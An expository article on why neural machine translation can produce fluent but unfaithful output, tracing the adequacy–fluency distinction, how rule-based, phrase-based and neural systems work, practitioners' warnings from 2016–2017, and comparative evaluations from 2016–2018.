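# Fluent but unfaithful output in neural machine translation, and the earlier warnings about it

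## Adequacy, fluency and three ways to build a translation system

In machine translation, a computer program converts text from one language into another without human intervention. Engineers have built such programs in three main ways, and *Machine translation* (Forcada Zubizarreta, 2022) gives their chronology. Rule-based systems, which apply dictionaries and grammar rules handwritten by experts, dominated from the 1950s until the 1990s. Statistical systems, which learn from large collections of existing translations, then began to displace them. Neural systems, in which one trained network writes the translation a piece at a time, have been in commercial use since 2016.

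Neural machine translation usually reads well, but it can leave out part of the source, add to it or state its opposite in sentences that look just like correct ones. People who had built the older systems warned about this when neural translation arrived. Their warnings were based on how the three kinds of system work and on the distinction between adequacy and fluency, which is older than all the statistical systems.

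### Two kinds of quality

Adequacy, which many writers call faithfulness, is how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys, with nothing added or changed. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation seems to someone who has not seen the source. For example, a German medicine leaflet might say *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht mit Milch ein*, "Do not take the tablets with milk". The translation "Tablets not with milk to take" is poor English, but a patient who reads it will still know to avoid milk. "Take the tablets with milk" is fluent, but it omits the "not" and so tells the patient to do what the leaflet warns against.

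Failures of adequacy have names of their own. The renderings below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission (or under-translation) | Source content is missing | Do not take the tablets. |
| Addition | The output has content that the source does not support | Do not take the tablets with milk or fruit juice. |
| Hallucination | The output is wholly or largely detached from the source, whether as fluent invention or as endless repetition | The committee will meet again on Thursday. |
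| Critical error | The meaning changes so that a reader could come to harm or be seriously misled | Take the tablets with milk. |

The categories overlap. "Take the tablets with milk" is both a critical error and an omission of a single word. "Do not take the tablets" could also be a critical error for a patient who needs them.

The distinction was already explicit in the 1966 report of ALPAC, an American advisory committee that recommended moving research money from machine translation to less ambitious goals. In an appendix, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) argued that a translation has two main characteristics, intelligibility and fidelity to the original, and that in principle either can be high while the other is low. He tested six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen raters who knew no Russian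 and eighteen who read scientific Russian well each scored 144 sentences on nine-point scales.

The raters judged intelligibility without looking at the original. Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters first got what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original (or a careful English version of it, if they didn't know Russian) and scored how much new information it gave them. A higher score meant a less faithful translation. Carroll reserved the top score for an original that "completely changes or reverses the meaning conveyed by the translation", as would happen with a leaflet whose translation dropped the word "not".

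Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 for intelligibility and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. The fidelity scores ranked the translations in almost exactly the same order. Carroll had separated the two characteristics in principle, but only a few individual sentences scored differently on one than on the other. Although the study covered only one book and six translations, it suggests that a reader in 1966 could tell a good deal about a machine translation's accuracy from its English, because garbled sentences were usually inaccurate too.

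The terms adequacy and fluency came into common use through evaluations sponsored in the 1990s by the American defence research agency DARPA (called ARPA for part of this period). In 1992 its evaluators had panels of professional translators grade the output, which was slow and hard to organise. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried a quicker method on the same output. Nine English speakers, who needed no foreign language, rated each translation from one to five, first for adequacy (how much of a human translation's content they could find in the machine's version, fragment by fragment) and then for fluency (how well-formed each sentence was). Adequacy took 11 minutes a passage and fluency four, compared with 26 for the panel, and both ratings separated the systems more sharply than the panel's grades had.

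By January 1994 the two ratings were standard, alongside a comprehension test. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In French–English translation, IBM's Candide, a pioneering statistical system, scored 0.524 for fluency, close behind the 0.554 of the leading system, XLT. The gap in adequacy was much wider, 0.638 against 0.786. This is only one test of one system, so it proves little, but it is an early case of a statistical translator coming closer to the leading system in fluency than in adequacy.

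### Rules written by hand

Forcada Zubizarreta describes most current rule-based systems as working in three stages: analysis, transfer and generation. In the analysis stage, the program first looks up each German word in the tablet sentence and works out its grammar. It has to recognise that *Nehmen* at the start and *ein* at the end are two halves of one verb, *einnehmen*, which means "take" when the object is a medicine and "capture" when it is a town. The result is roughly this description of the sentence: a negated polite command; verb *einnehmen*; object *Tablette*, definite and plural; accompaniment *Milch*.

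Transfer turns this into an English description. It replaces *einnehmen* with *take*, *Tablette* with *tablet* and *Milch* with *milk*, and drops *Sie* ("you") because English commands normally have no stated subject. Generation then applies English grammar. It puts "do not" before the verb to negate the command, adds an "s" to make *tablet* plural and places the accompaniment last, producing "Do not take the tablets with milk".

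After analysis, *nicht* is only a mark on the verb, and it can disappear at any stage. The analysis rules might fail on the split verb, leaving the program to translate fragments. A transfer rule for *einnehmen* with medicines might copy the object but not the negation mark, or the generation rules might lack a form for negative commands. Each of these is a mistake in something a person wrote. It will recur in every sentence that triggers the same rule, but a developer can find and correct that rule. The drawback of this design is awkward prose. According to Forcada Zubizarreta, the output of such systems is usually consistent but mechanical, and they are notorious for trouble with ambiguous words and structures.

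### Phrases learned from translations

A phrase-based system, the main kind of statistical system before 2016, uses a table of phrase pairs instead of grammar rules of this sort. The pairs are collected from translated texts, each with a probability, and a "phrase" is any unbroken run of words. In a sample table from *Statistical Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2005), the German *den Vorschlag* becomes "the proposal" with probability 0.6227, "the idea" with 0.0250 and "it" with 0.0068. A second component, the language model, scores how likely a run of words is to occur in English, regardless of the source text.

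The decoder, the part that searches for the best translation, builds the English from left to right. Koehn shows it starting with an empty translation, no source words covered and a probability of 1. At each step it picks a stretch of untranslated source words, adds an English phrase for them, marks them as covered and updates the score. It pursues many partial translations in parallel and discards weak ones. A successful path for the tablet sentence might run as follows, with one position for each of the eight German words and an asterisk for each word covered.

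| German phrase | English added | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *nicht* | do not | `----*---` |
| *Nehmen Sie* | take | `**--*---` |
| *die Tabletten* | the tablets | `*****---` |
| *mit Milch ein* | with milk | `********` |

A translation is finished only when all eight positions are marked, so the decoder cannot stop after "take the tablets", however good the English looks at that point. Neural systems lack this coverage requirement, and much of the later argument about neural translation depends on that difference.

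However, this guarantee does not stop a phrase pair from dropping a word. In the last row, the German *ein* has no English counterpart, which does no harm because "take" already includes its meaning. *An Empirical Study in Source Word Deletion for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) explains that a standard system cannot translate a single-word phrase into nothing, but a longer phrase pair can "tacitly" delete a word in its middle. A word at the edge of a phrase can be deleted in the same way. If the table pairs *die Tabletten nicht* with "the tablets", the decoder can produce "take the tablets with milk" and finish with all eight source words marked as covered.

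Such a pair could enter the table even from a correct translation. Suppose the training texts translate *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht nüchtern ein* (literally, do not take the tablets on an empty stomach) as "Take the tablets with food". Nothing in the English corresponds to *nicht* by itself, so the program that links words across the two languages may leave it unlinked. The usual extraction method then allows phrases to include the unlinked word along with its neighbours. In *Are Unaligned Words Important for Machine Translation?*, Zhang, Matusov and Ney (2009) found that about a quarter of the words in Chinese–English training data were unlinked under the most common linking method, and over a tenth even where people had drawn the links by hand. They traced both missing and superfluous words in the output to the ambiguous phrase pairs that result.

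Real systems did lose negations. Wetzel and Bond (2012), in *Enriching Parallel Corpora for Statistical Machine Translation with Semantic Negation Rephrasing*, cite a Japanese sentence meaning "You need not telephone me" that a state-of-the-art statistical system translated as "You need to call me". Dropped words were a familiar enough problem that Huck and Ney (2012), in *Insertion and Deletion Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, added scores that count apparently deleted and inserted words, to discourage the system from omitting content words. Coverage ensures that a phrase-based system processes every source word, but whether each word's meaning reaches the English depends on the phrase table.

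### One network and an end token

A neural system has neither grammar rules nor a phrase table. One network reads the source sentence, turns it into lists of numbers, and predicts the translation token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If x is the source and y the translation, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

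Each factor is the probability of the next token given the source and the tokens written so far. The last factor is the probability of a special end token, which marks the translation as complete. There are far too many possible translations to check them all, so most systems use beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step.

The tablet sentence is awkward for this procedure because English puts its negation first. *Nicht* is the fifth German word, but it has to affect the choice of the first English word, "Do" or "Take". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "Do" a probability of 0.6 and "Take" 0.3, and that every later token on either path, including the end token, has a probability of 0.95. The correct translation, "Do not take the tablets with milk", then scores higher, at 0.6 × 0.95⁷, or about 0.42, against 0.3 × 0.95⁵, or about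 0.23, for "Take the tablets with milk". If the first two probabilities were swapped, the wrong translation would score higher, and nothing after its first word would look odd, because "the tablets with milk" follows "Take" as naturally as it follows "Do not take".

No factor in the product records whether the system has accounted for each source word. *Nicht* influences the probabilities, and training strengthens that influence, but the network can produce the end token whenever it assigns it a high probability, even if *nicht* is still untranslated. Researchers began adding coverage models to neural systems as early as 2016.

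Attention is a set of weights, adding up to one, that the network computes afresh over the source words for each word it writes, so that it can draw more heavily on some than on others. While writing "Do", it might put most of the weight on *nicht*. The word with the most weight need not be the one being translated. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the weights with the links drawn by a conventional word-linking program. In five of six language directions, the source word with the highest weight was the linked one 72 to 78 per cent of the time. In German–English the figure was 14.9 per cent, because the weights were one position off. The translations were good anyway, so attention evidently did not have to be a word-by-word record of coverage.

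Koehn and Knowles also estimated how many source words each kind of system dropped. Of 64,379 German words, their neural system left 3,769 (5.9 per cent) without a counterpart in the English, and a phrase-based system of equal overall quality left 2,274 (3.5 per cent). These counts come from an automatic word-linking program, and some German words rightly have no English counterpart, so neither figure is an error rate. As the designs would lead one to expect, the neural figure is higher, but the phrase-based figure is also well above zero.

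Although neural systems drop more words overall, *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that two comparisons from 2016 and 2017 found them better at negation than statistical systems. Errors are clearly harder to trace in neural systems. A developer can look up which phrase pair produced each stretch of a phrase-based translation, but Forcada Zubizarreta notes that it is hard to establish where a given word in neural output came from. He adds that both kinds of system sometimes produce fluent text that does not translate the source, and that neural systems do so more often.

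### Automatic scores

Human ratings are too slow for developers who want to test a system every day. For most of the statistical period and well into the neural one, developers relied on BLEU, which counts how many single words and short word sequences the output shares with a human reference translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Against the reference "Do not take the tablets with milk", the output "Take the tablets with milk" scores about 67 out of 100, ignoring capitals and the full stop. Every sequence of one to four words in it appears in the reference, so it loses points only for length. "Avoid milk when taking these tablets", which is correct, scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

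Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of this, but dropping a "not" still lowers the score only slightly. The system that Wetzel and Bond examined scored 26.60 on positive sentences and 22.77 on negated ones. The system clearly had trouble with negation, but the gap doesn't measure how many translations reversed the meaning.

Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network trained to reproduce human ratings. COMET, one of the best known, appeared in 2020 and compares the output with both the source and a reference. Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is from the source and the output alone. It is therefore the only one of these methods that could be used to warn people while they are using a translation system, when no human translation exists.

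### The change of systems

The commercial change to neural translation was quick. Koehn and Knowles list deployments in 2016 by Google, the World Intellectual Property Organization, and SYSTRAN, whose rule-based system the United States Air Force had adopted in the 1970s. The move to LLM translators came later and more gradually. These are general large language models that a user prompts, or a developer further trains, to translate. From 2023 the organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation's annual contest, the field's main one, ranked such models alongside dedicated translation systems, and in 2024 the translation company DeepL introduced its own large language model. The product formula still describes how these models usually generate text. The source sentence is now part of a longer prompt, and the output still ends when the model produces an end token, whether or not the translation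 accounts for every source word.

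## What rule-based and statistical practitioners warned of

Neural translation met no united opposition when it reached the market in 2016. Several of the people best placed to criticise it were about to sell it or had worked on neural methods themselves. Their warnings about adequacy are scattered through a product report, a company essay, an analyst's commentary and a guide for translators, and most are only a sentence or two long.

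### The rule-based companies

Jean Senellart, the head of SYSTRAN, released commercial rule-based, statistical and neural translation systems. He compared the three in an interview in September 2016, a month before his company launched its neural product. He said rule-based systems got the terminology right but produced clumsy sentences. Statistical systems could store huge lists of terms, but they gave an illusion of fluency and sometimes mistranslated the text completely. Neural systems produced excellent sentence structure but retained terms less well. Senellart was thus already warning that smooth prose can hide a wrong translation, but he was talking about statistical systems. His main reservation about neural systems was that their choices could not be explained, and he expected them to need help from both older methods eventually.

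SYSTRAN's engineers came closer to the later warning. In *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016) analysed the errors that neural, statistical and rule-based systems made when translating between English and French. The most noticeable errors in the neural output were missing words and parts of sentences. They also noted that the translations are so fluent at first glance that readers overlook their faults. Senellart co-wrote the paper, which accompanied the first online demonstrations of SYSTRAN's own neural system, so this warning came from a developer of rule-based systems who was moving to neural translation.

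PROMT, another vendor of rule-based systems, emphasised predictability instead. In an undated comparison of its products, it calls the rule-based one "predictable and deterministic", in contrast to its statistical and hybrid ones. Its marketing for its neural product also describes rule-based output as predictable and statistical output as unpredictable, but says only that neural output is more fluent and readable than ever before. A predictable system can still be inaccurate, since it may make the same error every time. PROMT now sells a hybrid that analyses each piece of text and chooses between a neural and a rule-based engine.

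Nothing in these two companies' statements suggests that rule-based developers as a group foresaw the problem, but other companies may have said more.

### Koehn, CSA Research and Forcada

Philipp Koehn, a leading developer of phrase-based translation, gave a more direct warning in *The State of Neural Machine Translation (NMT)*, writing that a neural system may produce words that "look good in context but have little to do with the source sentence". The remark ends a paragraph about how hard neural systems are to debug, and Koehn did not develop it. He wrote the essay for Omniscien Technologies, a company for which he had helped to build customised systems. It is undated but mentions Google's announcement of September 2016. Koehn was not an opponent of neural translation, which he called "another step up the ladder". His colleagues at the University of Edinburgh had built the neural systems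 that won most language pairs in the main contest of 2016.

The following January, the translation industry analysts CSA Research published *Is Neural MT Really as Good as Human Translation?*, in which Arle Lommel examined the samples that Google had published with its new system. He found that the old phrase-based version "often sounded stilted but got the meaning right" where the neural version did not. He added that better-sounding output could be a problem if it led people to assume that the translation was accurate. Lommel gave no count of such cases, so this is an informed reader's impression.

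Mikel Forcada had helped to develop Apertium, a free rule-based system, and in 1997 had co-written a proposal for a neural design much like the modern one. In *Making sense of neural machine translation* (2017), written for professional translators, he reported that human judges usually found neural output much more fluent than statistical output. He reminded readers that a fluent translation may still differ in meaning from the original. He also warned translators who correct machine output that they would meet new kinds of error, such as a neural system writing "Norway" for "Tunisia" in an experiment by other researchers.

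### The argument in steps

None of these writers set out a complete argument, but their remarks fit together into one:

1. When a rule-based or phrase-based system fails, the failure usually shows, as an untranslated word or as broken grammar.
2. A neural system has no component that must account for every source word.
3. It writes fluently whether or not the translation is right.
4. People who cannot read the source judge a translation by its fluency.

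It follows that neural errors tend to be silent, meaning that nothing in the translation alerts the reader to them.

The architecture of older systems made some errors easier to see than those of neural systems, but the difference is one of degree. A system with no dictionary entry or phrase pair for a word normally copies the word into the output, where the reader can see it. According to Forcada, machine translation had until the arrival of neural systems contained either words seen in training or untranslated source words. Neural systems that assemble words from smaller pieces can invent new ones. Some of these are as easy to spot as an untranslated word, such as "vruts" for "pikes" and "yachtamaker" for "yachtwoman", both produced by a Czech–English system. But the same system also translated the Czech for "restaurateur" as "restorer", which a reader might well not question because it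 is an ordinary English word. Older systems also made errors that were hard to notice. A statistical system translated a Japanese sentence as "You need to call me", which is faultless English but the opposite of what the sentence meant.

The lack of a coverage requirement also comes from the architecture, and it had a consequence that users could see. Koehn noted that developers could only approximate the links between source and target words in neural output. Forcada gave an example from Google Translate, which was then switching to neural translation one language pair at a time. Users who moved the mouse over a translation could see which source phrase each piece came from if the pair still used the statistical system, but the neural system highlighted only whole sentences. People who did not know the source language had lost one of their few ways to notice that a phrase had not been translated.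 The lack of a coverage requirement permits omissions, but how many occur depends on what the network has learned and how the program searches for a translation.

Fluency comes partly from the system's design. Forcada compared the part of the network that writes the translation to the word prediction on a phone keyboard, except that it also has information about the source sentence. It learns in training which word is likely to come next, and likely words make readable sentences. The training data largely determines when those sentences depart from the source. Crego and colleagues had limited the length of sentences in their training texts, and they reported that the system did poorly on longer ones. They had also left out very short phrases and fragments, and it mistranslated those too. In English–Korean, errors in the training texts led it to convert sums of money into another currency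 when translating.

Koehn disagreed with Crego and colleagues at SYSTRAN about how much data a neural system needs. Koehn saw signs that neural systems did much worse than phrase-based ones when trained on very little text. The SYSTRAN engineers had the informal impression that neural translation learned better with less data, and gave Farsi–English as an example. Both could be right, because SYSTRAN had about 795,000 sentence pairs for Farsi–English, which is not a very small set.

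The last premise is about how readers judge translations, and Martindale and Carpuat (2018) stated it most clearly in *Fluency Over Adequacy*. Someone who uses machine translation to understand a foreign text can see at once how fluent the translation is but usually cannot tell how adequate it is. Fluency therefore affects trust immediately, while adequacy affects it only if the reader later learns that the translation was wrong. The paper called fluent but inadequate translations "misleading" and noted that neural systems were prone to producing fluent text unrelated to the source when training data was scarce or came from a different subject area. Whether readers are so easily misled is an empirical question that knowledge of translation systems cannot answer.

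The argument holds even if neural systems make fewer errors than the systems they replaced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system mistranslates 20 sentences in 100 and 15 of those errors are obvious, so the reader misses five. If a neural system mistranslates only 10 but just two of those errors are obvious, the reader misses eight. A defender of neural translation therefore has to show that it makes fewer *unnoticed* errors, which is harder than showing that it makes fewer errors overall. The critics needed figures on how many errors readers notice, but they offered none in 2016 and 2017.

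### Cost, terminology and opacity

Most criticism at the time concerned problems other than fluent but unfaithful output. Koehn thought the biggest obstacle to commercial use was training time, which ran to weeks on graphics processors costing about $2,000 each. He also objected that a vocabulary of about 50,000 words was too small for customers with many brand names, and that developers had few ways to adapt a neural system to a client's texts.

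Several of these complaints soon became weaker. CSA Research's *Neural MT Leaves the Lab for Beta and Third-Party Assessment* reports that in September 2016 Senellart conceded that neural translation took about ten times as long as statistical translation for some tasks. *SYSTRAN's continuing NMT evolution* (2016), a blog report on a company event, says that in December he claimed the production version was less than 20 per cent slower than SYSTRAN's existing hybrid. It also describes critics who thought neural systems were too slow and expensive to train for each business customer. Crego and colleagues had already tested a faster method, in which they took a general English–French system and trained it further on 4,393 lines of text from the European medicines regulator. Each pass took less than 50 seconds, compared with more than 17 hours to train a system on all the data from scratch,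 and the adapted system scored within one BLEU point of the fully trained one.

A translation system could be cheap, fast and easy to customise and still leave out a "not". Terminology is more relevant to faithfulness, since a wrong term can change the meaning, but a customer with a glossary can at least check for it. Opacity makes unnoticed errors harder to fix, though it doesn't cause them. Koehn saw little hope of tracing why a neural system had chosen a particular translation, so a developer might not know what to repair even after someone noticed an error.

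### How neural developers replied

Google had made its claims before most of these critics wrote. By 28 September, a commenter on *Google Translate is even better now* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, had quoted the headline that the new tool "scores nearly identically to human translators". According to CSA Research, Google also claimed to have cut translation errors by 55 to 85 per cent.

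CSA Research doubted that the figure measured errors. In Google's tests, people fluent in both languages scored each translation without counting its errors or grading their severity. The percentages appeared to show how far the new system had closed the gap between the old system's score and the human translators' score. If, for example, the old system averaged 4.0, human translators 5.0 and the new system 4.7, the new system would have closed 70 per cent of the gap. It would not necessarily have made 70 per cent fewer errors, and the remaining ones might be worse. Lommel also argued that such scoring favours natural-sounding translations over accurate ones, and that the human translations used for comparison were poor. If he was right, Google's figures could not be used to rebut the warning about adequacy, because a test that rewards fluency would miss fluent mistranslations.

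SYSTRAN was more careful and hired an outside firm, CrossLang, to run its evaluation. Three professional translators or linguists ranked translations of 100 sentences per language pair without knowing which were human. Crego and colleagues reported that, by this method, an English–Korean system adapted to computing texts did better than the human reference translation. The December blog report gives other figures for an English–Korean system adapted to the same field. Judges preferred the neural version for 38 per cent of sentences and the human one for 54 per cent, and rated 18 per cent as equal. These figures add up to 110, so at least one is wrong, but as they stand they put the human translation ahead. The judges ranked accuracy and fluency together, with accuracy as the priority, so a good rank does not show that a translation is faithful.

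Crego and colleagues reported that their reviewers found about half of the system's omissions acceptable. They took these as evidence that it could "summarize and get to the point" as a human translator would, and promised to fix the others. Some omissions are harmless, and good translators do drop redundant words, but they do so after understanding the text and deciding what matters. The paper offers no evidence that the network could distinguish a dispensable phrase from a vital one, and the half that reviewers rejected suggests that it often could not.

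The remaining replies were technical, and several brought back parts of the older systems. SYSTRAN's engineers replaced names and numbers in the source with labelled placeholders and ensured that each placeholder reached the translation, which amounts to a coverage requirement for a few kinds of word. They had not yet connected this feature in the first release. They also tried to bring attention closer to conventional word links by penalising the squared difference between them during training. The penalty gave large gains early in training, but a power cut stopped the comparison before they could see whether the gains lasted. They did not measure the penalty's effect on omissions.

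The engineers also trained neural networks to correct the output of SYSTRAN's rule-based system. For English–Korean, one network received both the source sentence and its rule-based translation, and its output scored better than that translation. Early in training, the added translation also helped it score better than a neural system given only the source sentence, but by the end the two scored about the same. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped rules would keep a neural system faithful, though the engineers measured quality with BLEU, a score that barely changes when a translation omits a "not".

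Koehn himself expected research to deal with most of the problems he listed, at least to some degree, within one to three years.

### What they knew before deployment

These warnings came after deployment had begun. Google had launched its neural service by the end of September 2016. SYSTRAN published its report alongside its own product in October, Koehn's essay refers to Google's launch, and CSA Research and Forcada wrote in 2017. When Koehn and Knowles published their experiments in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* in June 2017, several companies, including Google, Microsoft and SYSTRAN, had already launched neural systems. Some neural researchers were designing coverage models in 2016, so they knew about omissions before the builders of the older systems wrote about them.

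The architectural part of the objection required an understanding of the design but no experience of deployment, and that understanding was not rare among the builders of older systems. *From Feature to Paradigm* (2018), a survey of the field, dates the first proposals for neural translation to the late 1990s and the use of neural components inside statistical systems to 2006. Nobody could work out from the design how often real systems would drop or invent content, in which languages they would do so, or how often readers would notice.

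The starkest comparisons with the older systems came later. GDELT Project's *Experiments with machine translation when machines hallucinate write their own stories* reports tests on languages with little training data, in which one output reads like a nearly flawless translation but bears no resemblance to its source. The project, which monitors the world's news, calls this a textbook warning of the dangers of neural translation compared with statistical systems. By August 2026, the warning also covered LLM translators. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) says that fluent neural and LLM output can hide errors that emerge only when someone compares it with the source.

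## How early neural systems compared with the systems they replaced, 2016–2018

The critics of 2016 and 2017 offered almost no figures. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups measured the difference by translating the same texts with neural systems and older ones. The neural systems did better in most of these comparisons, often by a wide margin. They did badly when they had little training data or when the text was unlike that data, and they improved fluency much more than adequacy.

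### Overall quality

The earliest detailed comparison, by Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), used 600 sentences from transcribed speeches, translated from English into German. Professional translators corrected the output, and the number of changes they made was the measure of its errors. According to Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017), in *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?*, the neural output needed 26 per cent less correction than the best statistical system's.

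Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017) made a wider comparison in *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation*. They took the best neural and the best phrase-based entries in the field's main contest of 2016, in nine directions between English and five other languages. The neural entry had the higher BLEU score in seven of them, with a lead of 17.6 per cent in English–Finnish. The phrase-based entry led by just under 4 per cent in the other two, Romanian and Russian into English, although human judges preferred the neural translations from Romanian. The phrase-based entries were strong, and many already contained a neural language model.

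Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena had two annotators mark the errors in news translated from English into Croatian (*Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, 2017). The neural system made 54 per cent fewer errors than a standard phrase-based one. In a longer account of this work, *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), they found neural translation especially good at agreement between words that are far apart, which phrase-based systems handled poorly. Croatian has a lot of such agreement. But a wrong word ending often leaves the meaning clear, so a large fall in total errors does not guarantee a similar fall in errors of meaning.

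### Sentences chosen to be difficult

BLEU scores on ordinary text can hide large differences in what systems can translate. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, therefore wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French equivalents have a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes *Mary manque à John*, with the names swapped. The word-for-word version, *John manque à Mary*, is good French but means that Mary misses John.

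Three bilingual judges marked each translation yes or no for whether the system had dealt with the difficulty. Google's neural system succeeded on 68 per cent of the sentences. The researchers' own neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points more than their better phrase-based system on a standard test set, but it was 21 percentage points ahead on the difficult sentences. The researchers deliberately chose words that were common in the training data, so the test measures how well the systems handled grammar, not unfamiliar vocabulary.

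Rule-based translation did best in a test by Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues (2017), in *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines*. The group, led from the German research centre DFKI, compared Lucy, a commercial rule-based system, with several research systems and with Google Translate before and after it switched to neural translation. Each test sentence contained one known difficulty, such as an idiom or a rare tense. The table gives the percentage of items each system translated correctly. The figures for "other items" are derived from the published results for each category.

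| Items | Lucy (rule-based) | Google, neural | Google, phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, all 777 | 75% | 73% | 46% |
| – 529 verb forms | 91% | 80% | 59% |
| – 248 other items | 42% | 58% | 18% |
| English–German, all 820 | 83% | 76% | 35% |
| – 600 verb forms | 96% | 82% | 41% |
| – 220 other items | 47% | 59% | 19% |

Lucy's lead came entirely from the verbs. This early version of the test consisted largely of verbs in different tenses and moods, which the developers of a rule-based system write into it. On everything else, Google's neural system was well ahead. Lucy translated 7 per cent of the German multi-word expressions correctly (three out of 42), against 36 per cent for neural Google. Burchardt and colleagues warned that their selection did not reflect how often these difficulties occur in real text, and they declined to name an overall winner.

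The percentages also don't measure adequacy, because a linguist judged only the construction being tested and ignored other errors. One German sentence, meaning "Why did Mr Muschler stop painting?", uses a verb whose two parts are far apart. Lucy and neural Google both got credit for recognising the verb, even though both translations said he stopped a strike.

Some examples do show a change of meaning. *Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft* means "I would not have been allowed to read", and both Lucy and the old Google system translated it that way. The new Google system produced "I should not have read", which is good English but turns a lack of permission into a regret. Phrase-based translation had an advantage with idioms if they were in its phrase table. The old Google system correctly translated one as "bite the bullet", while Lucy and the new system had workers biting an acid apple.

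### Fluency improved more than accuracy

Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena assessed fluency and several kinds of error separately. They estimated fluency from perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so text that resembles ordinary news scores low on a model trained on news. Neural output had lower perplexity in eight of the nine translation directions and was 10.45 per cent lower on average. A neural language model might favour neural translations, but human judges in the 2016 contest had also found neural translations into English more fluent.

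They then used a program to sort the errors by comparing each translation with a human one.

| Reduction in errors, neural against phrase-based | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word endings | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Wrong word order | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| Missing, extra or wrong words | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Most adequacy errors belong in the last row, where neural translation brought almost no improvement. But the program compared the output with only one human translation, so it counted good synonyms as wrong words, and the true improvement in accuracy could have been larger.

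Direct human judgements of meaning were mixed. Castilho and colleagues describe a test on English–German product listings, with only 23,697 training examples. Eighteen native German speakers, shown a picture of each product, rated how much of the meaning the translations conveyed, from 1 (all) to 4 (none). A phrase-based system averaged 2.36 and an ordinary neural one 2.71. A second neural system, which also received the picture as input, matched the phrase-based score, but judges who ranked the translations put the phrase-based one first 56.3 per cent of the time and the picture-assisted one first 24.8 per cent. The small training set and ungrammatical listings made this a hard test for neural translation, though online shops need to translate such text.

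The same group had professional translators assess English course materials translated into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian. Van Brussel, Tezcan and Macken (2018) summarise the results in *A Fine-grained Error Analysis of NMT, PBMT and RBMT Output for English-to-Dutch*. Neural output was more fluent than phrase-based output in all four languages and contained more error-free sentences. In some of the languages, however, it had more omissions, additions and mistranslations. The translators also said that its errors were harder to identify, and correcting it saved them very little time.

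Van Brussel and colleagues carried out the most informative direct comparison of the three kinds of system. Annotators marked every error in the Dutch translations of 665 English sentences from non-fiction, journalism and corporate communications. The rule-based system was SYSTRAN's, and the other two were Google's.

| | Rule-based | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency errors | 1,831 | 1,531 | 719 |
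| Accuracy errors | 1,309 | 741 | 472 |
| Sentences without errors | 12% | 20% | 33% |
| Additions | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Omissions | 43 | 115 | 62 |
| Omissions not visible in the Dutch | 3 | 26 | 43 |

The neural system made 53 per cent fewer fluency errors and 36 per cent fewer accuracy errors than the phrase-based system. It was clearly the best of the three systems in both fluency and accuracy, and it almost never added content. The older output dated from 2014 and the neural output from June 2017, so part of the gain may reflect three years of general progress.

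The omissions are the best evidence for the critics' argument. An annotator read only the Dutch and judged whether each omission was evident. The neural system omitted content about half as often as the phrase-based one, but 43 of its omissions were not evident, or about one for every 15 sentences, compared with 26 for the phrase-based system. The neural system also left out more at a time, sometimes four words in a row. SYSTRAN's rule-based system made more than twice as many errors in total as the neural one, but only three of its omissions were not evident. It mostly dropped small grammatical words, and a reader could usually tell they were missing.

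Some invisible omissions hardly matter, as when "Grossman told me" became the Dutch for "Grossman said". In a more serious case, the English described a project with which "we would like to collaborate more effectively", and the Dutch presented this wish as a fact. The annotator already knew that each sentence contained an omission, so ordinary readers, who have no such warning, might miss more.

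The neural system's wrong words were much easier to see than its omissions. It produced 44 words that could never translate the source word, against nine for the phrase-based system and none for the rule-based one. It had a billboard "graze" the streets of Glasgow instead of gracing them, which a Dutch reader would probably find odd. More generally, word choices that seemed wrong in the Dutch rose from 181 in the phrase-based output to 304 in the neural output, and Van Brussel and colleagues noted that they often accompanied a mistranslation. Readers could therefore notice some neural errors from the Dutch alone.

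### Unfamiliar subjects

Koehn and Knowles reported the most striking failures. They trained neural and phrase-based systems on identical data, using five collections of German–English text: law, medicine, software, translations of the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five subjects.

Neither kind of system was consistently better when tested on the subject it was trained on. The neural systems scored higher on software and subtitles, and the phrase-based ones on law, medicine and the Koran. On other subjects, the neural systems were worse in almost every case. Systems trained on medical text and tested on legal text scored 3.9 BLEU points (neural) and 10.2 (phrase-based). Both scores are too low for the translations to have been much use, but the two kinds of system failed in different ways, which Koehn and Knowles illustrated with a line from the subtitles,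 *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you").

| Training data | Neural output | Phrase-based output |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
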